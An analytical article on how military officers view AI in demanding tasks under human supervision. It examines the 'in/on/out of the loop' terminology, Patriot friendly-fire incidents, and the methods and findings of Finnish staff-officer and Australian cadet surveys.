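# Military officers' attitudes to using AI for demanding tasks under human supervision

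## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, forecast supply needs, draft plans, track aircraft and guide weapons. How far they go in using it depends partly on their officers, who test and field these systems and are responsible for what their units do with them. Since 2019, researchers in several countries have asked officers and officer cadets which tasks they would give to AI and how much control they want a human to keep. The most direct answer comes from Finland, where Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students of the general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025. In a 2026 conference paper, *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, they report strong support for using AI in demanding military tasks, provided a human stays "on the loop".

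Writers on military AI use the phrase "in the loop" in several ways. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it. The human's position depends on what happens if the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless the person supervising it stops or overrides it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it.

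### An air-defence battery in three settings

The Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system that entered service in 1984, shows the difference within a single system. When its radar picks up an object heading towards the battery, the crew has little time to decide whether it is a missile, an enemy aircraft or a friendly one. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a course presentation at MIT, allows about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer in charge to check the object's identity and likely point of impact, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the missile's data, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile reached its target in three to four minutes.

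A crew can switch the same Patriot missile system between two modes, which Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the Army. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls the older manual style "in-the-loop" control and the newer style "on-the-loop" control. Bertuccelli calls them management by consent and management by exception.

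A Patriot in automatic mode takes the human out of the loop once the crew stops watching, though it has no third switch position for this. This seems to have happened during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a short item on a military news site, a Patriot crew took cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left its radar and launcher on automatic. The radar tracked an American F-16, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile at it. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* confirms that the F-16 disabled the battery and that no soldiers were hurt, but the claim that the crew had left the controls rests on StrategyPage.

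A better-documented case from the same war shows how a human can be mistaken about a system's setting. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect put a human back in the loop, because nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, expecting the system to wait for a further order. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

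Hawley concludes from these incidents that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Supervisors have to stay alert through long uneventful stretches and then judge an ambiguous case in seconds, which he thinks people are very bad at. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes a similar point about C-RAM, an Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, which formally puts a human in the loop, but the window is so short that some critics count the operator as out of it. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that a person on the loop will usually be able to pause, question and stop a machine the way Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be false. The test of doing nothing therefore establishes the human's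 formal position, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the person has the time, information and training to make use of it.

### Where the terms come from and how they slip

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, traces the terms to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Many military readers now take "the loop" as a reference to the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the fighter pilot John Boyd's account of action in combat, but engineers had applied the term to automated systems before Boyd's account. By 2012 Human Rights Watch was classifying weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. Its report *Losing Humanity* used "on the loop" for robots that select targets and apply force while an operator can override them.

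"On the loop" has also been used to call for less human involvement. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded the defence of North American airspace, told US senators that the military had to move from the human in the loop to the human on the loop, so that machines could act at the speed events required while people kept the decisions that were ethically theirs. Turunen and Keinonen present Finnish officers as attaching the same phrase to their support as a safeguard. The two uses are compatible but have opposite emphases, so a reader who meets the phrase in a survey report should ask what the human is supposed to be able to prevent.

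Whether a human is in the loop depends partly on which decisions the loop includes. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and works out the interception. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to release the missile, but out of it if it covers only the missile's choice of course. DiNapoli cites two opposing views, that of Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who places a human who only gives the initial order out of the loop, and that of James Baker, author of *The Centaur's Dilemma*, who holds that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. The Pentagon's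 directive on autonomous weapons avoids the problem by calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Even writers who agree on which decision they mean define the positions differently. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reserves "on the loop" for a system that selects targets and applies force without authorisation while a human supervises and can override it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, a study of senior US officers, uses "human on the loop" for systems in which humans supervise algorithms' recommendations. If such a recommendation has no effect until somebody accepts it, a test based on what happens when the human does nothing would place that human in the loop. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, prefer a gradual scale. The human starts as the decision-maker, then becomes a supervisor with authority over choices that the software has already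 filtered and ranked, and finally exercises influence mainly upstream, through design and authorisation. Unlike the three labels, this scale shows that a person can approve every action and still choose only among options a machine has narrowed down. However, it does not give a survey respondent a clear line to accept or reject.

DiNapoli concludes that the Department of Defense should drop the loop terms and ask for "meaningful human control" instead. His objection is strong when the terms are used as bare slogans, but much weaker once a writer names the decision and the default, as in "the system fires at each incoming drone unless the operator stops it". His complaint that the terms set no minimum quality for the human's contribution still applies, since a person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on counts as much as one who understands the situation.

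Suppose an officer agrees in a survey that AI may help with targeting as long as a human is on the loop. Under The Cipher Brief's definition, that answer endorses a weapon that fires without approval, but under Lushenko's it may endorse only advisory software. Only a definition in the questionnaire can show which meaning the officer had in mind. The Finnish questionnaire did not define the term, and none of its six statements names a position in the loop. "Human-on-the-Loop" is Turunen and Keinonen's own summary. In the written comments they describe, officers wrote of keeping humans "in the loop" and of the human having the last word. The comments support the claim that these officers want a human involved, but do not show whether they would accept a system that acts unless somebody objects. The phrase "the last word" suggests that some would not.

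### Two scales: the task and the control

Surveys also tend to conflate how demanding a task is with how much control the human keeps. Here, a demanding military task is one that goes beyond routine data collection and monitoring, such as planning, building the operational picture, issuing orders or selecting targets. A machine can do any of these under tight human control or under none. The table places four tasks on both scales. The ratings in its second column are rough judgements that officers could reasonably dispute.

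| Task | How demanding | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Low for routine resupply, higher for planning a campaign | An officer approves each proposed delivery | Deliveries leave unless an officer cancels them | Deliveries leave with nobody watching |
| Common operational picture | High; harm comes indirectly, through decisions based on it | An analyst confirms each new track before it appears | Tracks appear at once and an analyst can correct them | Tracks appear and feed other systems unchecked |
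| Orders to soldiers | High; an order can put lives at risk | A commander signs each drafted order | Orders go out unless the commander stops them | Orders go out with no commander following them |
| Strikes | Highest, because the result may be lethal and irreversible | An operator authorises each attack | The weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it | The weapon attacks with no one able to intervene |

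A task can be demanding because it is difficult or because its consequences are grave. Building the common operational picture, the shared display of forces, threats and events on which commanders base their decisions, is difficult but kills nobody directly. Shooting down a rocket on a predictable path may require simpler computation than merging reports from land, sea, air and cyberspace into that display, but it involves firing a weapon. DiNapoli limits his argument for meaningful control to targeting and similar uses such as missile defence; logistics, training and administration seem less problematic to him. An officer who shares that view might let software run resupply unsupervised but insist on approving every strike. In a survey about "military AI" in general, this consistent position would look like ambivalence.

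The Finnish statements show how the two scales can be confused. One is that advanced AI "could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers". A respondent who disagrees may object to machines giving orders at all, or only to their doing so "independently", and the rating does not distinguish the two objections. Another statement would limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Rejecting it means wanting AI in more demanding work, but the answer does not show how much control the respondent would keep there. Support for using AI in demanding tasks is therefore not evidence of support for loose supervision.

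### What the survey methods can show

Each Finnish statement is a Likert-type item, which respondents rate from 1 ("fully disagree") to 5 ("fully agree"). Turunen and Keinonen count how many respondents chose each answer and do not combine the items into a score. The counts show how a group divides over a particular wording, and repeating the item two years later can show whether a later group divides differently. However, they cannot show which part of the statement influenced people's answers. A 3 may also come from an officer with no opinion or from one who would agree under conditions the statement leaves out. Written comments help with both problems, but only for the respondents who write them.

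A conjoint experiment takes the description apart. Lushenko gave officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a large war. Software varied nine features at random, among them the system's purpose, its precision, its degree of autonomy, the civilian casualties and the regulation in force. After each description the officer rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The main result is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a feature set at level a instead of a baseline level b, it is

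AMCE = E[Y(a, Z) − Y(b, Z)],

where Y is the rating, Z stands for all the other features, and E is the average over respondents and over the random combinations of Z. Because chance decides the combinations, a plain difference in average ratings estimates the effect. In one of Lushenko's models, changing the purpose from strikes to intelligence collection raises trust by 0.07, which is a little over a quarter of a step on the original five-point scale.

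The method can therefore separate officers' attitudes to the task from their attitudes to the level of control, which a single statement about "independent" AI cannot do. However, random assignment produces some odd combinations, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties, and officers rate systems they have never used. The wording can also be vague. Lushenko's baseline for autonomy is a "mixed-initiative" setting that keeps a degree of human control, and a respondent could take that to mean a system that waits for approval or one that proceeds unless stopped.

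The two studies also differ in the attitudes they measure. Approval is support for adopting or using a system. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one believes it will reliably perform as expected. Officers can approve of systems they do not trust. Turunen and Keinonen report that respondents defended military AI partly because Russia uses it, a reason that would apply even to a mediocre system. Someone may also trust an autonomous weapon to hit its target but still oppose it, for instance because no human could fairly answer for a wrongful death. Of the Finnish statements, the one about limiting AI to routine tasks measures approval and the one about relying directly on an AI-generated operational picture measures trust, so a percentage from one should not be used as a measure of the other.

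People can also place high trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. Hawley describes how the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War pleased with the Patriot, grew complacent and relied on automatic mode more than its performance justified. A supervisor who trusts the machine has less reason to step in, and when the supervisor is on the loop, the machine acts unless the supervisor stops it.

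## Finnish general staff officers, 2023 and 2025

Finland prepares officers for its highest military posts on a single course, which leads to the general staff officer's degree. When Turunen and Keinonen began their survey in 2023, an officer needed this degree to become a colonel or the naval equivalent. About 80 officers took the course at a time, and a new group started every second year, according to the Finnish Government's bill to reform the course, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi Maanpuolustuskorkeakoulusta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2024). The survey therefore reached many of the officers from whom Finland will choose its senior commanders.

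Both researchers are at the Finnish National Defence University, which runs the course. Turunen specialises in cyber defence and the law of war, and Keinonen is a lieutenant colonel who teaches cyber and information operations. They collected the answers on Moodle, an online learning platform, and 134 officers replied, 69 per cent of those invited. The respondents came from all branches of the Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and had served for ten to fifteen years.

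Each respondent had to rate six statements, three about AI and three about cyber warfare, and could add a comment after each rating. About 68 per cent, or some 91 people, wrote comments. Turunen and Keinonen grouped the comments by the recurring themes they found in them. They present the ratings in charts. Their text describes the results with words such as "many", "several" and "the majority" instead of percentages, so it doesn't specify how many officers shared a given view.

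Turunen and Keinonen wanted to learn how officers see AI and cyber operations as elements of modern war. They worked from a constructivist theory, in which the character of war is partly a matter of shared beliefs about threats and how to meet them. The evidence on supervision comes mostly from what officers chose to write, because they did not design the questionnaire to find out how closely a human should supervise a machine.

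### Two assumptions behind every answer

Officers had to assume that no law prevented what each statement described and that other NATO members had already approved a similar solution. Both assumptions probably raised support for AI. Officers who would normally refuse a system because it might be unlawful had to put that reason aside. Allied approval suggests that other armed forces have tested the system, that their lawyers have examined it, and that a country that refuses it may be out of step with its partners.

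The second assumption may have strongly influenced this group. Finland joined NATO on 4 April 2023. The Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee noted in its report on the reform bill, *Valiokunnan mietintö PuVM 5/2024 vp* (2024), that membership had increased the need for general staff officers in NATO's command structure and as liaison officers in allied headquarters. People preparing for such posts have a strong reason to accept a system that allies already use.

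There is a case for telling officers to assume that the AI is lawful and has allied approval. They differ in how well they know the law, and their military judgement would be hard to identify if many of the answers were guesses about treaties. However, the ratings describe attitudes only to AI that meets those conditions. Support for the same system might be lower if its legality were in dispute, but the survey cannot show by how much, because every respondent received the same assumptions. Turunen and Keinonen could have measured the effect by leaving the assumptions out for a random half of the group, much as Lushenko varied the regulation in force.

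Although respondents were told to assume that the use of AI was legal and acceptable to allies, several commented that criminal law, as well as ethics, was a reason to keep a human responsible for lethal force. They had not necessarily ignored the instruction. A lawful system can still kill the wrong person, and a court would then have to decide who was responsible. The assumptions make support for AI look stronger than it might otherwise be, but they gave officers no reason to ask for human control, which is the other half of the main finding.

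### AI that gives orders to soldiers

The first statement describes advanced AI that independently runs a limited military operation and gives orders to soldiers. Many respondents wrote that AI cannot and should not make decisions for humans, especially decisions that affect human lives, the use of lethal force or legal liability. They were happy for it to support decisions as long as a human made the final one.

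In a second group of comments, officers praised AI as a tool for planning, analysis and preparation. They thought AI could realistically produce command structures, build a picture of the situation, and model options and risks. Some thought it would also be useful for giving orders, because it is rational, efficient and fast. Other respondents thought current AI was not yet developed enough, but expected its role in limited tasks to grow.

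In these comments, officers were answering two different questions, because "could" in the statement is ambiguous. It can mean that advanced AI would be able to manage an operation, or that armed forces should allow it to. Officers who wrote that AI is still too immature were judging its ability, while those who insisted on human responsibility for lethal force were judging what armed forces should permit. An officer who believed that AI would manage the operation perfectly well, but that no army should let it, could reasonably have answered either 1 or 5.

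Turunen and Keinonen found no evidence in the comments that respondents had misunderstood the questions, but they report that many found the boundaries hard to define because "strictly limited" is ambiguous. These officers had understood the sentence and noticed that it did not specify what they were rating. One may have imagined an order to move a fuel truck, and another an order to attack a village. If so, the chart combines ratings of different things, which are not comparable.

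Orders to humans are a hard case even when the wording is clear. Some respondents suggested, however, that AI could issue an order just as well as a human when an order is necessary and there is practically no alternative to it. For example, a system could tell everyone in an area to take cover as soon as radar detects incoming shells. Having a commander approve the message first would only delay it.

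The argument works as long as the system has the facts right. An order can seem unavoidable because the picture of the situation is false. The Patriot battery that destroyed an American F-18 in 2003 was responding to a false missile track, and had the track been real, there would have been little choice but to fire. The order to take cover is a good candidate for automation because a mistake would mean only a few unnecessary minutes in a trench. The harm a wrong order would do matters more, and the lack of alternatives less, than the officers' comments imply.

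Another suggestion was that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to humans. If the purpose is to keep a human between the software and the use of force, this has the opposite effect. An autonomous weapon carries out the order, whereas a soldier can still hesitate, ask a question or refuse if the order is plainly unlawful, although a soldier with little information may not see what is wrong with it.

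The suggestion makes better sense as a view about command. Soldiers who obey a superior accept that person's authority over their lives, and an officer may think that no machine should have such authority, however good its orders are. Turunen and Keinonen come close to this view when they argue that leadership is a more important issue than keeping humans involved in operations, because AI cannot set an example, strengthen fighters' motivation or replace a leader's understanding of human factors. An officer who agrees might let software direct a group of drones but not command any soldiers.

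The ratings cannot separate these concerns, because the statement mentions orders to soldiers but not to machines. Some officers may give a low rating because they object to software as a commander, and others because they fear it will kill the wrong people. The first group might accept an autonomous air-defence gun that the second would reject.

### Limiting AI to routine tasks

The second statement was that AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring. The headline finding that officers support AI in demanding tasks is based largely on their rejection of this limit. Several respondents called the limit harmful and a deliberate weakening of one's own performance. They wanted armed forces to set limits case by case, according to how reliable, secure and usable each system is. They also wanted AI to support decisions and take on certain combat-related tasks, with humans keeping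 responsibility and staying "in the loop". The paper does not specify which tasks these were.

Respondents who favoured the limit cited the current state of AI and the human capacity for innovative thinking that takes many dimensions into account. They also mentioned ethical and moral requirements.

A low rating on this statement does not by itself show support for demanding uses, because officers may reject the limit for different reasons. One may think AI should draft operational plans, another may think it should help to select targets, and a third may have no task in mind but dislike fixed rules for a technology that changes quickly. In their comments, officers did name decision support as something they wanted, but the comments do not show that most of those who rejected the limit would accept AI in every kind of demanding work.

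People who answer surveys have some tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. Agreeing with the routine-only limit meant favouring less AI, so this tendency would have made officers look more cautious than they were. It would have made them look more enthusiastic on the statements about giving orders and about relying on an operational picture. Their rejection of the routine-only limit is therefore somewhat more convincing than equally strong agreement with either of those statements would be.

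Turunen and Keinonen describe a "significant change" in the autumn 2025 answers to this statement, which the comments also strongly reflected. The majority of responses now supported armed forces using AI to its full extent and as widely as possible. Respondents argued that limits would only give the adversary an advantage, and that not all actors are as rational as Western countries.

The researchers report no statistical test, so "significant" here means only that the change looked large or important to them. They also mention no comparable change in the answers about AI giving orders or about relying on its operational picture. This omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with officers coming to want AI in more kinds of work without becoming more willing to let it act alone.

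### Relying on an AI-made operational picture

The third statement is "I could directly rely on the common operational picture generated by an AI system". It refers to multi-domain operations, which combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Unlike the other two AI statements, it is about the respondent's own conduct.

Many officers said they could trust the picture if the system had been sufficiently tested, had proved reliable in practice, and could be understood by its users. Some emphasised that AI can combine vast amounts of data, makes fewer mistakes than a single human, and is particularly good in complex multi-domain settings. Many distinguished between the present and the future, and said they did "not yet completely" trust it. Officers also mentioned the need to fight an opponent's AI.

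Even officers who thought an AI-made picture was often better than a human-made one wanted a human to help interpret it. Strictly speaking, this is disagreement with the statement, because a commander who waits for an analyst's interpretation does not rely on the picture "directly". Another officer with the same opinion might have chosen 4 because the system performs most of the task. Officers who would act identically in a command post could therefore have given different ratings.

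A human interpreter may have little left to interpret if the software merges thousands of reports and shows the analyst only the result. An analyst can correct the system's picture only by knowing something the system does not, or by noticing that the picture makes no sense. The analyst would need access to the underlying reports and enough time to check at least some of them. The officers' condition that the system's logic be understandable addresses part of this problem, and Turunen and Keinonen list such transparency among their three main findings.

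The officers also consider such understanding difficult to achieve. They warn that learning systems may change themselves in ways that neither the designer nor the user can trace. Many AI systems stop learning once they are in service, but even a fixed model can be too complex for an officer to follow. Testing then matters more. A commander may reasonably rely on a picture without understanding how the software produced it if tests under realistic conditions show how often it is wrong and in what circumstances. Not all of the officers would accept this, since many named testing and understanding together.

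The answers to one of the cyber statements help to show how much certainty these officers expect. The statement was that armed forces should refrain from cyber operations whose consequences they do not precisely know. Respondents replied that no military action offers complete certainty, and gave artillery and nuclear weapons as examples. Some thought the existing safeguards were sufficient: positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage, and a risk assessment. Others saw cyber operations as a less violent option to try before physical force, but thought the effects on bystanders, society and infrastructure must still be analysed.

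Officers who accept this much uncertainty in cyber operations are unlikely to require a flawless AI system. To trust an AI-made picture, they require known reliability, a standard they could apply to any weapon. They also wrote that risk depends on the situation, and that they would act even when information was lacking to defend the state's existence but would be more cautious in an offensive. The three AI statements don't specify what kind of war the respondent should imagine. An officer who insists on human approval when thinking about a limited operation abroad might relax that demand during an invasion of Finland, so the comments about human control are an uncertain guide to how these officers would behave in the war they train for.

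### Who answered, and when

Turunen and Keinonen do not say how many officers answered in each round. They give the years as 2023 and 2025 in the abstract, refer to courses "between 2023 and 2025" when describing their method, and single out autumn 2025 in the results. If 134 replies amount to 69 per cent, they invited about 194 people, which is also hard to reconcile with the size of the course.

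The old course took about 80 students. According to the Defence Committee, the reform replaced this two-year degree with a one-year course that can start every year, and the first selection under the new system admitted 50. Two old courses would give about 160 students, one old and one new about 130, and all three about 210. The figure of 194 is closest to three courses with some students missing, but it would also fit a survey that invited some students twice. Turunen and Keinonen write of 134 individuals, which counts against double replies. A table of invitations and replies by round would have shown which explanation is correct.

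If the autumn 2025 respondents were the first students of the new course, they had been selected differently, which affects how to read the change in their answers. The committee reports that 82 officers applied for the course then running and 80 got in, whereas 90 applied for the new one and 50 got in. The new students would also have completed a shorter staff course first, which the old degree did not require. Nothing suggests that either difference makes people favour AI, but a tougher selection might bring in more ambitious officers, or younger ones with more experience of the technology. The survey compares different groups rather than following the same people, so it cannot show that anybody changed their mind.

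Chance could also account for a moderate change. Suppose that 67 officers answered in each round and that opinion was close to evenly divided. If each group is treated as a random sample of similar officers, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.25/67 + 0.25/67) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 percentage points. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent would then mean little, while a rise from 50 to 80 per cent would be hard to put down to luck. With rounds of unequal size the margin would be wider.

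A separate survey of the same course suggests that students were already enthusiastic about AI in 2024. In *Näkemyksiä Naton uusista teknologioista, laaja-alaisista taidoista ja niiden oppimismenetelmistä*, a study of views on new technologies and skills, Mononen and Pulkka asked 48 students how useful ten technologies would be to the Finnish Defence Forces by 2030, on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey ran from 8 April to 14 May 2024. AI had the largest share of students choosing 4 or 5, at 81.3 per cent, followed by electronics and electromagnetic technology at 79.2 per cent and data analytics at 75 per cent. All three had an average score of 4.15.

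Mononen and Pulkka listed autonomous systems and robots separately, and 66.7 per cent of the students rated them 4 or 5. The gap of almost 15 points may reflect the limits and cost of the technology more than reluctance to let machines act alone, since the question concerned usefulness within six years. The researchers also interviewed seven staff members of Finnish military schools, who described current autonomy as mostly low-level and the advanced technology as expensive. The interviewees also wondered how far one can trust AI and how much decision-making power one can give it, which the students' ratings of usefulness did not measure.

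### How much of the headline finding holds

Turunen and Keinonen's statement that officers "strongly support" AI in demanding tasks is credible as a description of the general mood. It is consistent with the comments against the routine-only limit, the majority for wide use in autumn 2025 and the high ratings that Mononen and Pulkka recorded in 2024. If a large majority of respondents rejected the limit, the officers who did not reply are unlikely to change the overall result. For example, if three-quarters of respondents (about 100 officers) rejected it, just over half of the invited group would still be against it even if all of the roughly 60 non-respondents would have accepted it. If only 60 per cent of respondents rejected it, the non-respondents could reverse the majority.

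The phrase "demanding military tasks" is broader than the evidence. The comments show support for using AI in planning, modelling options and risks, decision support and, with conditions, building the operational picture. They also suggest that, with a few exceptions, officers would not let AI command soldiers independently. No statement covered selecting targets or firing weapons, so the survey does not show how many officers would accept AI involvement in either. Each topic also had only one statement. Several statements about giving orders, for example to supply troops, infantry and drones, would have let Turunen and Keinonen check whether officers answered consistently and which details affected their answers.

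The condition that a human remain involved comes from officers' written comments. Officers raised it in response to more than one statement, though nothing in the wording prompted them to, so the concern is probably real and common among those who commented. This does not show that every supporter of AI attaches the condition. Roughly a third of the respondents wrote no comments, and people with reservations have more reason to explain a rating than people without any. Some of those who rated AI highly without commenting may have wanted less supervision than their colleagues described, or may have taken supervision for granted.

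The label "Human-on-the-Loop" is the least well-supported part, because officers asked for the last word, which means approving an action before it happens. Turunen and Keinonen also discuss a much looser idea of human involvement. They argue that the decision remains with a human because a commander will always decide whether to use an AI-operated weapon or give AI a certain task. By that standard, the decision would still be a human's if a commander activated a weapon that then chose its own targets for a week with nobody watching.

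Few of the officers who wanted a human to decide on lethal force can have meant that, but they could not rule it out on the questionnaire. The questionnaire could have described one system, such as a gun that shoots down incoming drones, in each of the three loop positions and asked officers which they would accept.

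## Australian officer cadets, 2019

Four years before the first Finnish round, a survey in Canberra asked about armed robots, which the Finnish statements left out. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports the answers of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen (the Navy's term for its cadets) at the Australian Defence Force Academy, where future officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force train together. Galliott and Wyatt believed this was the largest survey of serving military personnel on autonomous technology up to that time.

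Almost all the respondents (97.6 per cent) were between 18 and 24. The Army supplied 45 per cent of them, the Air Force 33 per cent and the Navy 22 per cent, with a roughly even spread across the years of study. Women made up 26.8 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent of Australia's junior officers. Galliott and Wyatt do not explain how they recruited the cadets or what share of the academy replied, so despite the size of the sample, it is hard to judge whether cadets with strong views on robots were more likely to take part.

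### Where willingness turns into reluctance

The cadets rated how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included "potentially lethal robots". The questionnaire described four such robots, each more independent than the last. The table gives the results, some of which are calculated from the counts and service figures that Galliott and Wyatt report.

| Robot | Human's part | Willing or somewhat willing | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
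|---|---|---|---|
| Fully operated | An operator controls every function | About 94% | 3.3% |
| Partly preprogrammed | An operator controls the robot, which can perform some functions by itself | About 87% | 6% |
| Area-bound | The robot decides how to use force in a predefined area, without needing direct oversight | 51.7% | About 32% |
| Self-tasking | The robot creates and completes its own tasks anywhere, without needing human input | Below 53%, including 13.2% fully willing | About 47% |

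Cadets' willingness to deploy fell by about 35 percentage points between the partly preprogrammed robot and the area-bound one, by far the largest drop recorded. At that step the operator gives up control and the machine begins to decide how to use force. A slim majority were still willing to deploy with the area-bound robot, but only 15.8 per cent of cadets were fully willing, while about 36 per cent were somewhat willing. The share who were unsure rose from 6.8 to 16.6 per cent.

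Galliott and Wyatt place the loss of majority support one step later. They write that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons, and The Canberra Times reported the same. Galliott and Wyatt's own breakdown by service contradicts this. For the self-tasking robot, 41.9 per cent of Navy respondents, 48.2 per cent of Army respondents and 50 per cent of Air Force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. With each service weighted by its size, the total is about 47 per cent, and no weighting could bring it above 50.

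The weaker claim that most cadets were not willing is probably true. If as many were unsure about the self-tasking robot as about the area-bound one, only about 36 per cent would have been willing to any degree. But cadets who were unsure had not refused, and a demonstration or a better description might have persuaded them.

Army cadets were less willing to accept the area-bound robot than Navy and Air Force cadets. Of the 365 Army cadets who answered, 189 were unwilling, somewhat unwilling or unsure, leaving just over 48 per cent willing, compared with about 55 per cent of Navy and Air Force respondents combined. Future infantry officers have reason to be more wary because they may have to work close to the robot, whereas sailors are more likely to encounter automation as part of a ship's defences. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that service culture explains the whole difference, because the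 cadets had so far trained mostly together.

Some of the differences between services may also be due to chance. With about 180 Navy and 270 Air Force respondents, the 95 per cent margin of error for a difference between the two is around nine percentage points, and they differed by eight points on the self-tasking robot.

The scale doesn't include a robot with a human on the loop, which would fall between the partly preprogrammed and the area-bound robots. If support for it fell between support for a robot under an operator's control and support for one that needs no direct oversight, 52 to 87 per cent of cadets would have been willing to deploy with it. That range is too wide to be much use, and it covers the same arrangement that Turunen and Keinonen say Finnish officers support. The range also depends on how cadets read the phrase "without the need for direct human oversight". Some may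 have imagined an officer at a screen, since a robot that doesn't need a supervisor may still have one.

The last step on the scale changes too many features at once. The self-tasking robot has no set area, invents its own tasks, matches human decision-making and learns from its mistakes. A cadet could object to any of these. Learning in the field is a separate worry, because the robot may behave differently a month after passing its tests. An experiment that varied the features separately, as Lushenko's did with American officers, could have shown which ones cadets objected to.

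### What willingness to deploy measures

Willingness to deploy beside a robot is a more personal measure than approval, because the answers mix judgements about the weapon with feelings about danger and obedience. A cadet might want Australia to own autonomous submarines but not want to walk behind an armed machine that could mistake a comrade for an enemy. Another might feel a strong duty to follow orders, and so be willing to deploy with equipment they think the government should never have bought.

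The measure still has practical value, because junior officers have a large influence on whether anybody uses a system after a general has approved its purchase. Galliott and Wyatt give the example of a lieutenant who does not want a lethal robot in the platoon. The soldiers are unlikely to trust the robot if their commander doesn't, and the unit may ignore it or leave it behind, whatever official doctrine prescribes.

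Wording seems to have affected the answers even for the least autonomous robots. Twenty-seven cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot whose every function a human controls, and 49 with the partly preprogrammed one. Galliott and Wyatt point out that these descriptions would also fit equipment already in service, such as the remotely operated turret on the Bushmaster armoured vehicle. They doubt that cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with such a turret, and suggest that the idea of a lethal robot itself influenced the answers. Careless answering could also account for some of the 27, who were about 3 per cent of the sample.

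The descriptions also left out any reason for using the robots and covered only their independence. In a 2016 American study that Galliott and Wyatt cite, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 per cent when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. Many of the Australian cadets might likewise have accepted the area-bound robot if they had read that it would find roadside bombs or halve the platoon's casualties.

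Galliott and Wyatt's research was partly a test of the common assumption that military people are more favourable to autonomous weapons than civilians. In a 2019 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 59 per cent of 1,000 Australians opposed these weapons, 16 per cent supported them and 25 per cent were unsure. Opposition was lower among the cadets, at 47 per cent, but their survey asked about serving beside the weapons, while the poll asked about their use. The figures therefore show that military training had not made the cadets enthusiastic, but not whether they were more favourable than the public.

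### Safety and accuracy before accountability

The cadets also rated how important 13 possible risks were to their views. Accuracy in identifying and targeting came first, with over 86 per cent calling it important, followed by safety at 83 per cent. Loss of human control was important to 75.5 per cent, accountability to 59.4 per cent, damage to command authority to 53.8 per cent, and damage to unit cohesion to 45.4 per cent.

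The Canberra Times reported that safety was the main reason 80 per cent of the trainee officers gave for being unwilling. That misdescribes the question, because every cadet could rate every risk as important, including those who were happy to deploy with any robot on the list. A high rating for safety therefore doesn't show that a cadet was unwilling.

Galliott and Wyatt similarly overstate their findings when they call safety, accuracy and reliability the most influential factors in determining willingness. To establish that, they would have to show that cadets who cared most about safety were less willing than those who cared less. They do not report this comparison, which would be difficult to make because so few cadets thought safety unimportant. The ratings establish only a rough order of concern.

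The gap between control and accountability in that ranking suggests that more cadets feared a robot doing something nobody intended than feared being unable to say afterwards who was to blame. Galliott and Wyatt read it this way, though they add that officers have to think about accountability in any case. Accountability was still a significant concern, since a further 29.1 per cent called it somewhat important. But the emphasis differs from that of the Finnish officers, who often mentioned legal responsibility when they explained why a human should decide on lethal force. Inexperience could explain the difference, since a 20-year-old cadet has not yet signed an order that might lead to an investigation.

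Among the potential benefits, cadets cared most about protecting people. Between 83 and 89 per cent rated it important that robots might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians. Far fewer rated new jobs and skills (33.6 per cent) or lower costs (26.5 per cent) as important, although defence planners often cite lower costs as an argument for autonomous systems.

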